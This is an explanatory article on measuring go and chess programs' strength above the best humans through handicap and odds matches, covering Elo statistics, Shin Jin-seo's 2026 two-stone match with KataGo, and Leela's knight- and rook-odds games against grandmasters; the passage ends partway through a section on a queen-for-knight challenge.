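# Measuring strength above the best human with odds and handicap matches

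## What does it mean to play above the best human, and why is the gap hard to measure?

In a handicap match, the weaker side gets an advantage before play begins. Go players have given stones, and chess players pieces or time, for centuries, mostly to make games between unequal people worth playing. Chess programs, or engines, have outplayed even masters since the late twentieth century, and go programs overtook the leading professionals about ten years ago. A person has almost no chance against such a program on level terms, but the right handicap can make the games close, and the size of that handicap is a measure of how far ahead the program is.

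In an even game, neither side gets an advantage. DeepMind's program AlphaGo won even matches against Lee Sedol of South Korea, 4–1 in 2016, and Ke Jie of China, 3–0 in 2017 (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026).

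The human ceiling is the level of the best human. Suppose that program A beats the best people every time, and that a newer program B beats A in three games out of four. B is clearly stronger, but both score 100% in even matches against people, so more of those games will not separate them. Any test on which the best people already get full marks has the same problem. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list tests that do not saturate at human level as an open research challenge.

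### From rating gaps to scores

Chess and go organisations express playing strength as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, the Hungarian-American physicist and chess master who devised the system. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)),

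where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

Behind this formula is an older and simpler one, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each player a positive number S for strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = S_A/(S_A + S_B).

A player who wins 75% of the games is therefore three times as strong as the opponent. Strength here means only this, and Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, writes that "strength is whatever increases the odds of success". If each player in a line beats the previous one 75% of the time, their strengths are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. These numbers soon become unwieldy, so the Elo system uses a logarithmic rating R, where S = 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the fraction S_A/(S_A + S_B) and dividing the top and bottom by S_A gives the Elo formula.

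The constant 400 means that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(-0.5) is 0.316, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%. It is 1/1.1, or 91%, for 400 points and 1/1.01, or 99%, for 800 points. The curve flattens quickly, so the first 200 points raise the expected score by 26 percentage points, while the 200 points between 800 and 1,000 raise it by about 0.7.

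The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. As Wise notes, adding 500 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The formula is also only a model. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg studied large databases of human and computer games and found that real games depart from it somewhat. It is still good enough to show why one-sided matches measure strength so poorly.

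### Why one-sided matches carry little information

Let the stronger side win each game with probability p, and let the match last n games. Chance makes the number of wins vary from match to match, with a standard deviation of sqrt(n·p(1-p)). To turn that spread into rating points, one has to know how many extra wins one extra point of rating brings. The slope of the Elo curve supplies the answer: n·p(1-p)·ln(10)/400. Dividing the spread by the slope, as Wise does, gives the standard error of the estimated gap, which is roughly the distance by which the estimate typically misses the truth:

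standard error ≈ 174/sqrt(n·p(1-p)) points.

The 174 is 400/ln(10). For a given number of games, the precision depends on p(1-p), which is 0.25 when the sides are equal and shrinks towards zero as one side becomes stronger. At a gap of 800 points it is 0.0098, about 25 times smaller. The number of wins then fluctuates only a fifth as much as in an even pairing. This smaller fluctuation helps, but it is outweighed because each rating point changes the expected number of wins only about 1/25 as much. The same precision therefore takes about 25 times as many games.

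| Rating gap | Odds on the stronger side | Expected score | Games for a standard error of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 48 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 66 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 146 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 1,231 |

No grandmaster is going to sit down for 1,231 games against an engine in order to lose about 1,219 of them.

Draws reduce the standard error somewhat, because the calculation treats every game as won or lost, and a drawn game adds less random variation than a decisive one. Berg found that strong engines with equal ratings drew between 46% and 84% of their games. At 84%, the standard error falls by more than half. Go has no draws when the komi includes a half-point, so the formula applies unchanged.

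Matches between people and programs are short, so estimates of the gap in strength have large errors. A 2–1 result suggests a gap of 120 points, but the standard error for three close games is about 200, so the loser could be the better player. Lee Sedol's 1–4 loss implies a gap of about 240 points, with an error nearly as large.

Ke Jie's 0–3 loss can't be converted into a rating gap. When one side wins every game, the gap that best fits the result is infinite, so the match gives only a lower bound. Even that bound is weak, because a player facing an exact equal would win three games in a row one time in eight. A sweep of 100 games gives a stronger bound, since a gap below about 600 points would produce one less than 5% of the time. But the sweep is also compatible with a gap of 900, 1,500 or 5,000 points. Winning 1,000 games in a row would raise the bound by only another 400 points.

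The remedy is to arrange close games, and one way is to match programs against other programs of similar strength. During AlphaGo's development, according to Wise, each new version played 400 games against the best earlier one and had to score 55% to replace it. That threshold corresponds to a gap of 35 rating points, with a standard error of about 17, so the developers could detect an improvement that no human opponent would have noticed. A rating pool is a set of players whose ratings come from games among themselves, and a pool of programs can extend far above the human ceiling. But placing that pool on a human scale requires games between people and programs, and near or above the ceiling those games are again too lopsided to measure strength well.

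### How a handicap brings the information back

The other way to get close games is to keep the human opponent and change the terms. *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* (Moreland and Superdock, 2018) illustrates this with American football. A team normally wins by scoring more points than its opponent, but a win can also be defined as scoring at least n + 1 points more, which amounts to an n-point handicap. The paper calculates Elo ratings under this definition for a wide range of n, using National Football League games from 2009 to 2017. At large values of n, the handicapped team hardly ever wins, so there is too little data for reliable ratings. The ratings are most reliable at the value of n where wins and losses are equally common.

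In football, a handicap can be applied after the match by adjusting the score, because the score shows the margin of victory. A chess result has no margin, and the margin in Go is a poor measure of strength because a player who is safely ahead has no reason to win by more. So in both games the handicap must be set before play starts, and both sides then compete under it.

If a handicap is worth v rating points to the side that receives it, the stronger side's expected score becomes

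E = 1/(1 + 10^(-(d - v)/400)).

When v equals d, the exponent is zero and each side scores 50%. This break-even handicap returns p(1-p) to its maximum of 0.25. It also makes it possible to compare programs stronger than the best human by their results against that human. If one program breaks even with the best human at two stones and another at three, the second is stronger against that opponent, although both would win every even game.

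Nobody knows the break-even handicap in advance, but testers can find it by raising the handicap one step whenever the stronger side wins and lowering it one step whenever that side loses. If the gap is 800 points and each step is worth 200, the stronger side's chances in the first four games are 99%, 97%, 91% and 76%, as long as it keeps winning. It wins all four about two times in three, and its chance in the fifth game is then exactly 50%. After that, the handicap moves back and forth around the break-even value, because the stronger side loses more often than it wins when the handicap is above that value and wins more often than it loses when the handicap is below it. Japanese go players used a slower version of this rule in the *jubango*, a ten-game match. A player who fell four wins behind was "beaten down", and the match continued on terms that suited a difference of one more rank.

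The rule quickly brings a match to the handicaps where games are informative, but it doesn't increase the number of games a human can play. With steps of 200 points, three games at the break-even handicap still leave an uncertainty of about 200 points.

### Stones, komi, pieces and time

In go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives extra points called komi, 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. In the smallest traditional handicap, the weaker player takes Black and the komi is dropped, or cut to half a point to prevent a tie. Larger handicaps place black stones on the board before White's first move, from two stones up to nine in the traditional series. Among amateurs, one stone corresponds to one rank.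 羊城晚报 puts the two stones that Shin received at a lead of about 17 points. Players can also give Black points instead of stones, which they call reverse komi.

A handicap lead in Go shrinks during the game because the weaker player keeps making small errors, and the stronger player, White, needs enough moves to benefit from them. Games are shorter on smaller boards, so each handicap stone is worth more there. A stone is worth about two and a half to three ranks on a 13 by 13 board and about six on a 9 by 9 board.

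Chess players call handicaps "odds". The stronger player starts without a pawn, a knight, a rook or the queen, listed here from smallest handicap to largest. A common small handicap was "pawn and move", in which the stronger player took Black, and so moved second, and started without the f-pawn, the pawn in front of the king's bishop. In the nineteenth century odds served as the first chess rating system. A "rook player" was an amateur who needed rook odds against a master. Players began using time odds when the chess clock was introduced. The stronger player might get one or two minutes for the whole game while the other gets five. With an engine, one can limit computation per move instead.

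### When a handicap measures strength

A handicap is a usable measure of strength if it comes in graded steps, more of it always helps the weaker side, and it leaves the task essentially the same.

Go handicaps can be adjusted coarsely with stones and finely with komi, and time handicaps can be adjusted more finely still. Removing chess pieces gives only coarse steps, so players have had to fill the gaps with combinations, such as a knight plus the first move, which falls between knight odds and rook odds. A gap between steps is tolerable if there are results on both sides of it. For example, if a program scores 70% when it gives two stones and 40% when it gives three, the corresponding rating differences are +147 and −70 points, and a straight line between them crosses zero at about two and two-thirds stones.

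The requirement that more help must always improve the weaker side's score is easier to overlook. Removing any of the stronger side's pawns except the f-pawn opens a line for a rook, bishop or queen, which partly offsets the handicap, so chess players settled on the f-pawn. Extra thinking time is more doubtful, because a player who has not found the right move in an hour may not find it in two. If the score stops changing as the handicap grows, there may be no break-even point, and if extra help sometimes hurts, there may be several.

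Keeping the task the same is the hardest of the three, because large gaps call for large handicaps. Go is still recognisable with a two-stone handicap, but play becomes strange beyond nine stones. When a chess handicap gives free opening moves, a special rule must stop pieces from crossing the middle of the board, because three free moves can otherwise be enough to force immediate checkmate. The old *pion coiffé*, or capped pawn, was an extreme handicap in which the stronger player had to deliver checkmate with one marked pawn. Players considered this about equal to starting without a queen. But the weaker player could win by sacrificing anything, even the queen, to capture that pawn, a skill that doesn't necessarily reflect strength at chess.

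## How many stones can the best go program give the best human?

The best go program can give the best human about two stones. The main evidence is Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo in July 2026, but it lasted only three games, and the time limits and the program's settings also favoured Shin. When professionals played a different program at two stones in January 2018, they lost almost nine games in ten.

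David Wu leads the development of KataGo, an open-source program, and volunteers donate computing power to train it. Earlier go programs estimated only the probability of winning. KataGo also estimates the margin in points, which is how people judge a position, so professionals began using it to study. Shin could therefore run his opponent, KataGo, at home.

### The match of July 2026

In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American go teacher Nate Morse about the match. According to Morse, two Korean businessmen who follow professional go arranged it and hope to hold one every year. Professionals had played many handicap games against programs before, but casually and online. This time the winner's prize was 250 million won and a car.

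Shin played Black and started with two stones on the board, and KataGo received half a point of komi. Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090s, gaming graphics cards sold since 2020. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) also describes an unusual rule that let players resign only when at least 30 points behind or after losing a large group of stones.

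Shin planned to settle large areas early, avoid fights and reach the endgame with part of his lead. He thought that if he was still about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game, he could hold out until the endgame.

The plan failed in game 1, on 17 July. On the third move KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that all his preparation had gone to waste within two moves and that he had felt like asking for a restart. Morse thinks Shin took the strange move as a sign that KataGo was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively and then had to play too aggressively to compensate. A small mistake at move 90 left him needing to kill a white group in the centre, which he could not do. The game lasted 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026).

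Two days later Shin opened with the "flying knife", one of the longest *joseki*. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner, that gives both sides a fair result. A commenter on Hacker News writes that some variations of the flying knife run to more than 50 moves and estimates that Shin's took up about a quarter of the board. Shin had studied the sequence with AI and memorized the correct replies, so he lost almost nothing while following it. When it ended, his handicap was almost intact and KataGo had less empty board on which to catch up.

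KataGo counterattacked in the middle game, and for a while Shin thought he was losing. But he survived the fight, made no errors in the endgame and won by 4.5 points after 4 hours and 50 minutes. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) calls it the first win by any professional over KataGo in an official game.

Game 3, on 21 July, went almost entirely to plan. KataGo played a different opening, Shin answered quietly, and neither side started a large fight. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin attacked at move 80, built a strong position from the top of the board to the centre and turned it into territory. He then played safe and won by 11.5 points. He told reporters that he would like to play on less favourable terms next time, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

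### What two stones are worth in points

A two-stone handicap is worth about one and a half moves. Black has two stones on the board before White answers, instead of the one in an even game. This is as if White had passed once, which is worth one full move. The other half comes from Black's advantage of moving first. That advantage is only half a move because Black is one stone ahead after each black move and level again after each white one. Komi normally cancels it, but here komi was only half a point, so Shin kept nearly all of the advantage.

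The same reasoning gives the handicap's value in points. If a fair komi is about 7 points and makes up for half a move, a full move at the start of the game is worth about 14. One and a half moves are then worth 21 points, or 20.5 after subtracting the half-point komi. Published estimates are a little lower. 羊城晚报 gave about 17, Morse says 18 to 18.5, and 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts Shin's lead at the start of game 3 at 18.5. The simple calculation is probably too high because it values every extra move equally, when a second may add less than the first.

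By this rule, n stones without komi are worth n − ½ moves, so a third stone would add roughly 14 points to a lead of 18.5. As a result, a program that is slightly too strong to give two stones may be much too weak to give three.

信報 also puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of game 3 at 99%. This kind of figure comes from a go program's evaluation and applies to a game in which both sides play about as well as the program, so it shows how large an 18.5-point lead is between equal players. Shin had lost game 1 with the same lead.

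If the starting lead was 18.5 points, the final margins show how much of it he gave back.

| Game | Result for Shin | Moves | Points given back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (17 July) | Lost by resignation | 245 | More than the whole lead |
| 2 (19 July) | Won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| 3 (21 July) | Won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

Seven points is about the value of komi. Taken at face value, game 3 would mean that Shin could have played KataGo closely without handicap stones, just by moving first and giving no komi. Morse draws this inference, calls it absurd, and adds that he doesn't really believe it.

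The 7 points Shin lost with a large lead do not predict what he would lose with a small one. He gave back some of those points on purpose, choosing moves that lost a little but kept the position simple. With a lead of 7 points he could not have done this safely, and he would have had to accept the complicated fights he was avoiding. The 7 points could therefore be too high an estimate, because part of the loss was voluntary, or too low, because a closer game would have been harder to play.

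### Earlier handicap games

Eight years before the match, the Chinese company Tencent upgraded its program Fine Art and let professionals challenge it online at two stones. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P* reports 34 such games after the upgrade of 10 January 2018, of which Fine Art won 30. One of those wins was against Ke Jie, who lost on 17 January in 77 moves, when a game between evenly matched professionals usually lasts well over twice as long.

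Fine Art's score of 30 out of 34 (88%) puts it about 350 Elo points ahead even after giving two stones, with a standard error of about 93. Two stones were therefore clearly too few for the average challenger. Ke Jie, however, conceded that Fine Art was as strong as him after giving two stones. If he was right, the break-even handicap for the best human was already about two in 2018, but this is one player's judgement after a heavy defeat.

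The handicap is larger for players below the top. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team and a strong amateur, said that the Master version of AlphaGo had given him four stones and beaten him in slow games.

The next well-known test was Lee Sedol's farewell match in December 2019 against HanDol, a program from the Korean company NHN. The handicap changed after each game depending on the result, much like the step-by-step rule for finding a break-even handicap. Lee began with two stones but gave HanDol 7.5 points of komi, so his lead was about 11 or 12 points, well below Shin's. He won that game in 92 moves after HanDol missed a capture. The second game was therefore even, and he lost it. The organisers went back to two stones for the third game, and he lost again.

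Lee's results are consistent with a break-even handicap near two stones, but also with many other handicaps. He won largely because the program made a single blunder, which is weak evidence of the gap in ordinary play. A program that makes such a blunder in one game out of ten will lose that game at almost any handicap.

### What three games can establish

Shin's match shows that the best human can beat a top program at two stones in a serious game without tricking it into a blunder. As far as Morse knows, Shin did not use the special positions that had earlier let much weaker players confuse KataGo.

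The match says far less about how often Shin would win. Let q be his chance in each game. A player with chance q wins at least two games out of three with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

At q = 50% this probability is 50%, so the result is what one would expect at the break-even handicap. But it would also be unsurprising at q = 30%, where it happens about one time in five, or at q = 80%. The usual 95% confidence interval for two wins in three games runs from 9% to 99%, so Shin with two stones could be anywhere from about 390 rating points weaker than KataGo to about 830 points stronger.

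The match can cast doubt on specific claims. If Shin had only the 12% chance per game that Fine Art's challengers had in 2018, he would have won two or more of the three games about 4% of the time. So either he was lucky, or the player, the program or the terms differed in some way from 2018.

Morse says that when professionals do beat Fine Art at two stones, they usually win by 0.5 or 1.5 points, and occasionally by 3.5. Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. This is slight further evidence that he wasn't merely lucky, since a lucky player would probably have won by less.

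More games would make the estimate more precise, but only slowly. Getting the standard error down to 50 rating points takes 48 games even when the sides are equally matched. With an annual match of three games, that would take sixteen years, and both Shin's and KataGo's strength would have changed by then.

### Why did Shin do so much better than the professionals of 2018?

The most hopeful explanation is that people have improved by studying with AI. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match, says the event was meant to show this. Shin is the obvious example. According to 羊城晚报, he spends more than ten hours a day with AI programs, and 37.5% of his moves are the ones AI recommends, against an average of 28.5%. His study visibly helped him in game 2, because he had learned the long opening from AI analysis.

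But professionals as a group show no sign of closing the gap. Fine Art won 88% of its two-stone games in January 2018, and Morse puts its current rate at about 90%, perhaps slightly less against the very best. If professionals have become stronger, so has Fine Art. Some of what Shin learned from KataGo may also apply only to KataGo. Someone who memorises a program's usual replies will do better against that program than against an equally strong one that plays differently, and the match can't separate this advantage from a general gain in strength.

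Shin may be an exception. A Hacker News commenter who follows the unofficial world ratings puts him about 120 points above the second-ranked player and guesses that KataGo could give any other professional three or four stones. The 120 points alone would not be enough. A player who wins 12% of games would win about 21% after gaining 120 points, and would then win at least two games out of three only about 11% of the time. Going from 12% to 50% per game takes the full 350 points.

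Fine Art's challengers, however, were a mix of professionals, most of them rated some way below the world's second-best player. Shin's lead over them could well approach 350 rating points. His exceptional strength is therefore the simplest explanation for much of the difference, if rating differences between people carry over to handicap games against programs. Nobody has tested that with enough games to be sure.

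The time limits are harder to assess. Go Magic describes Shin's extra time as part of the handicap, "designed to give both sides a roughly equal chance". In game 2 White played about 145 moves, so KataGo used at most 48 minutes of the 4 hours and 50 minutes, and Shin used the other four hours. Morse says each side has one minute a move in the online games against Fine Art. Over 145 moves that adds up to nearly two and a half hours, which is not so different from Shin's four. Shin benefited mainly from being able to spend half an hour on a difficult decision and a few seconds on an easy one.

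Two Hacker News commenters disagree about whether the 20-second limit hurt KataGo. One calls it a second handicap, since the program "couldn't read deep". The other replies that 20 seconds on this hardware is enough to examine over 100,000 continuations, and that more than 10,000 is already overkill for a current KataGo. Neither offers measurements. If the second commenter is right, the time limits mattered mostly because of how long they gave Shin to think, and a longer limit for KataGo would have changed little.

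The program's settings probably mattered more. KataGo learns mostly from games between equals, so it avoids moves that are slightly inferior against the perfect reply, even if no person is likely to find that reply. A player who is 18 points behind needs such moves. KataGo has a handicap mode, trained against copies of itself that search less, in which it plays more aggressively. Morse says the organisers had turned down some of these features for the match, and he thinks KataGo could have won game 2 with the mode on.

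Game 1 gives this explanation some support. KataGo's odd third move looked to Morse like a product of the handicap mode, because KataGo would very rarely choose it otherwise, though the small amount of randomness in the program's search may have produced it. KataGo won only this game, and it was the only one in which it opened as a handicap player would. One game proves little, but Shin's account of how the move upset him makes the connection plausible.

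The time limits, the ban on pondering and the reduced handicap features all favoured Shin. So although two stones may be close to break-even under the July 2026 terms, KataGo at its best settings can probably give him more. The organisers have talked of testing this next year by allowing pondering and turning on the handicap mode while keeping two stones. If Shin then loses, they will know that the settings matter but not which one. Changing one setting at a time would be more informative but would take another year for each.

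### Points instead of stones

If the break-even handicap lies between two and three stones, the organisers can only estimate it from matches at those two handicaps. Reverse komi avoids this problem because it sets the handicap in points, with steps as small as one point, and a stone is worth about fourteen of those steps.

One reader on Go Magic's course page would have preferred to see Shin play KataGo with a 19-point handicap instead of two stones. If Shin had won, the next game could have been at 15 or 12 points. The only traditional handicap smaller than two stones is taking Black without komi, which cuts the lead from about 18 points to about 7.

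Reverse komi also allows all the ordinary openings, because the board starts empty. In a two-stone game, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move, which rules out some of those openings. Morse takes 35 points of reverse komi from KataGo when he practices, and likes it because he can "play a normal game". By the rule of 14 points a move, his 35 points are worth about three stones.

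Points and extra stones may not be interchangeable as handicaps, even when a program values them equally. Points are certain from the start, but the value of an extra stone depends on how well Black uses it. Morse says that Shin read individual lines as well as KataGo or better, and that the program's real advantage was its judgement of whole positions. A player like that might prefer points, which need no judgement to use. But extra stones help Black in fights, where KataGo is most dangerous. Only matches between the same players under both handicaps could show which effect is larger.

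A points handicap could also rank players. Each player would face a fixed version of a program, with a fixed amount of computation per move, and their rank would be the reverse komi at which they won half the games. Players could then compare ranks without playing each other, and the scale would not drift as players improved, because the program would stay the same. The best human's rank would be above zero, and a future program could be ranked on the same scale by having it receive or give reverse komi.

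It's less clear that such numbers could be added and subtracted. If the program gives Shin 18 points and another professional 28, Shin would not necessarily break even when giving that professional 10. Players give up part of a lead to simplify the game, as in game 3, and a player who needs less simplicity can give up less. The ranks would also reward familiarity with how one program plays, and everyone who took the test seriously would practise against it. Replacing the program with a newer version would reduce this problem, but the two versions would then have to play each other to keep the scale's zero in the same place.

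## How many pieces can a chess engine give a grandmaster?

Chess handicaps come in coarser steps than go handicaps, but there are far more games to learn from. Masters have played odds matches against engines since 2007, and by December 2025 one family of programs had played more than a million odds games online. In slow games an engine can now give a strong grandmaster about a knight, though the best players would probably need less. In fast games it can start without a rook and still beat most of the world's top players.

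A chess time limit of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. Classical games give each player at least an hour, rapid games at least ten minutes, blitz games at least three minutes, and bullet games less than three. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) rates players on their over-the-board games and awards three main titles: FIDE Master at a rating of about 2300, International Master at 2400 and grandmaster at 2500.

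### Rybka and Komodo

In the early matches the handicap was usually a pawn. Rybka, then the strongest engine, gave a pawn to grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest in March 2007 and won 5½–2½. Grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili drew 4–4 at a similar handicap. A knight was far too large a handicap, and a FIDE Master who received one won all four games.

In September 2008 Rybka played Vadim Milov, who was ranked 28th in the world with a rating of 2705. The host was Larry Kaufman, an American master who worked on Rybka and has been involved in most of the important odds matches since. *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) describes eight games, played at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, on three sets of terms. In two games Milov's only advantage was the white pieces, and he scored ½. In two more Rybka also removed its f-pawn, and he scored 1½. In the last four Rybka removed a rook and Milov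 a knight, a handicap called "the exchange", and he scored 2½. He won the match 4½–3½.

Kaufman then turned this result into a rating for Rybka. He estimated that the exchange handicap was worth about 450 rating points to a player of Milov's strength, pawn and move 500, and the white pieces alone 50. The average over the eight games is 363 points. Adding that to Milov's 2705 gives 3068. Because Rybka scored slightly less than half, its performance rating, the rating at which its actual score would be the expected one, was about 3025. The 363 points are the least certain part of this calculation, because Kaufman extrapolated them from fast games between engines. If a pawn is worth less to a person than to an engine, Rybka's rating was lower than 3025.

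Komodo, the next engine Kaufman worked on, played odds matches from 2015. By then giving a knight was no longer hopeless, but it was still too much against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. That is a score of 33%, which corresponds to a deficit of 120 rating points.

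### Leela gives a knight

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. In November 2023 its developers put a version on Lichess, a free chess server, where anyone could play it at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) explains that the bot grew out of a new contempt feature, a setting that makes an engine assume a weaker opponent and avoid simplification.

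Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, reports that the bot scored 505 points from 551 blitz games against people online in one month when it started without its queenside knight. But on 30 March 2024 it lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara, rated 2688, despite running on four of the fastest consumer graphics cards then on sale. To prepare, Navara had played through more than 250 odds games by hand. He aimed to keep his king safe, exchange queens and avoid complications, much as Shin later did against KataGo.

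Navara won the first two games, at 5+3, so easily that he cut his own time to make the match more even. He scored 4½ out of 6 at 3+2 and ½ out of 2 at 3+1.

In 2024, volunteers trained a new network for games in which Leela starts a piece down. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 using this network in an unofficial match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. According to Marcogio9, no engine had beaten a grandmaster in an official knight-odds match at that speed.

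In December the bot played grandmaster Awonder Liang, whose rating of 2687 was almost the same as Navara's. Kaufman (2024) gives the terms in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Play would start at 10+5, Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games, and the first side to win six games would win the match. Leela won after 14 games, with six wins, seven draws and one loss. All six wins came in the ten games at 3+2. Liang won one of the four slower games and drew the other three.

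Comparing Navara with Liang gives a rough idea of how much the bot improved in nine months. They had the same rating and the same handicap, and both played part of their match at 3+2. Navara scored 75% in those games and Liang 20%, a difference of about 430 rating points. The standard error is about 170, and Navara may have prepared more thoroughly, but the difference is too large to be explained by luck alone.

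| Date | Opponent (FIDE rating) | Time limit | Opponent's score at knight odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara (2688) | 5+3 | 2 out of 2 |
| March 2024 | Navara | 3+2 | 4½ out of 6 |
| March 2024 | Navara | 3+1 | ½ out of 2 |
| Autumn 2024 | Lenderman | 15+10 | 3 out of 18 |
| December 2024 | Liang (2687) | Slower than 3+2 | 2½ out of 4 |
| December 2024 | Liang | 3+2 | 2 out of 10 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin (2473) | 60+30 | 4½ out of 8 |
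| January 2025 | Caruana (world no. 2) | 3+2 | ½ out of 9 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | 3+2 | 2 out of 16 |

The match with Joel Benjamin in January 2025 was the bot's first at a classical time limit. Benjamin, a former US champion, had advised IBM's Deep Blue team for the 1997 match with Garry Kasparov and had played odds matches against Rybka and Komodo. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his rating as 2473, down from a peak of 2620. Leela played White in every game, without its queenside knight in half of them and without its kingside knight in the other half.

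Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. Leela's operators then raised its search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew four. Blass (2025) and Kaufman discuss the result in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, which also shows that the choice of knight mattered. Leela scored 50% without the kingside knight but struggled without the queenside knight. Its performance rating over all eight games was about 2430, with a standard error of about 75.

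Leela spent only about a second on each move. One forum member complained that the handicap was really a knight plus time odds of a hundred to one. Kaufman (2025) replies in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that more time would have hurt Leela, because a deeper search finds that every move loses and the engine then stops playing the moves that would trouble a person.

At blitz, grandmasters had almost no chance. Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8½–½ the day after the Benjamin match. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, won his first game, lost the next ten, and finished with 2 points out of 16 (12.5%). According to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version before that match, without a win.

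### Larger handicaps at blitz

Since knight odds no longer made blitz games close, Nakamura tried rook odds. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura lost again, 9½–4½ over 14 games at 3+2, even though he also had White in eight of them. He had expected the larger handicap to help more. Other elite players did no better. Between February and December 2025, Leela played 59 rook-odds blitz games against identified members of the top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714, and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2909, higher than any person's classical rating has ever been.

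At bullet speed, even an extra queen can be too small an advantage for a strong human to beat an engine. By late January 2025, the queen-odds bot had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58 against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, at one minute per player. Nakamura drew his bullet match at queen odds.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The best evidence on large handicaps in slow games comes from an event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, which Uri Blass organised and partly funded. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played two rounds at 90+30, mostly at rook odds. They used real boards and entered their moves on Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* explains that wins and draws earned prize money to encourage players to try hard, and that the setting ruled out cheating. Leela played up to twelve games at once, at blitz speed, on Kaufman's home computer.

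The handicap in the second round depended partly on the result of the first, an idea Kaufman had proposed after the Milov match. Two players who had beaten Leela at rook odds then played at knight odds and lost. One who had lost at rook odds received odds of two knights instead.

In the 31 rook-odds games, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, so this score gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, with a standard error of about 57. More than half of the games were against players with a national master title or higher.

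| Leela's opponents at rook odds | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled players | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Others | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 | about 2210 |
| All | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |

Leela therefore performed about 200 points better against the stronger group. If a rook were worth a fixed number of rating points, the two figures would be roughly equal. Kaufman says this pattern is normal for the odds bots and attributes it to draws. Leela plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50%, so when the opening goes badly it allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

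The Jerusalem games do not support this, because the titled players drew 29% of their games and the others 21%. With so few games, chance could explain much of the 200-point difference, whose standard error is nearly 120.

Kaufman also looked at how well people had to play to win. Lichess compares each player's moves with those of a strong engine and gives an accuracy score out of 100%. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97%, and some players who scored 90–92% lost. The winners simplified into endgames where the extra rook decided the game. The losers usually went wrong in complicated positions, often when short of time. Kaufman says that in these losses, one serious error made the game close, and the player then lost it through a series of smaller ones.

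Leela did less well in five more games at two-knight odds, with one win, three draws and one loss, for a performance rating of only 1743. One game was drawn because Kaufman's computer crashed, and three were against children aged 12 or 13, who are often stronger than their ratings. Kaufman thinks the true break-even rating against adults is closer to 2000, but that is a large correction to base on five games.

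### Queen for knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games, with Leela starting each game without its queen and the player without a knight. Contestants had to reveal their identity, have a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and finish within 16 hours. They could try as often as they liked.

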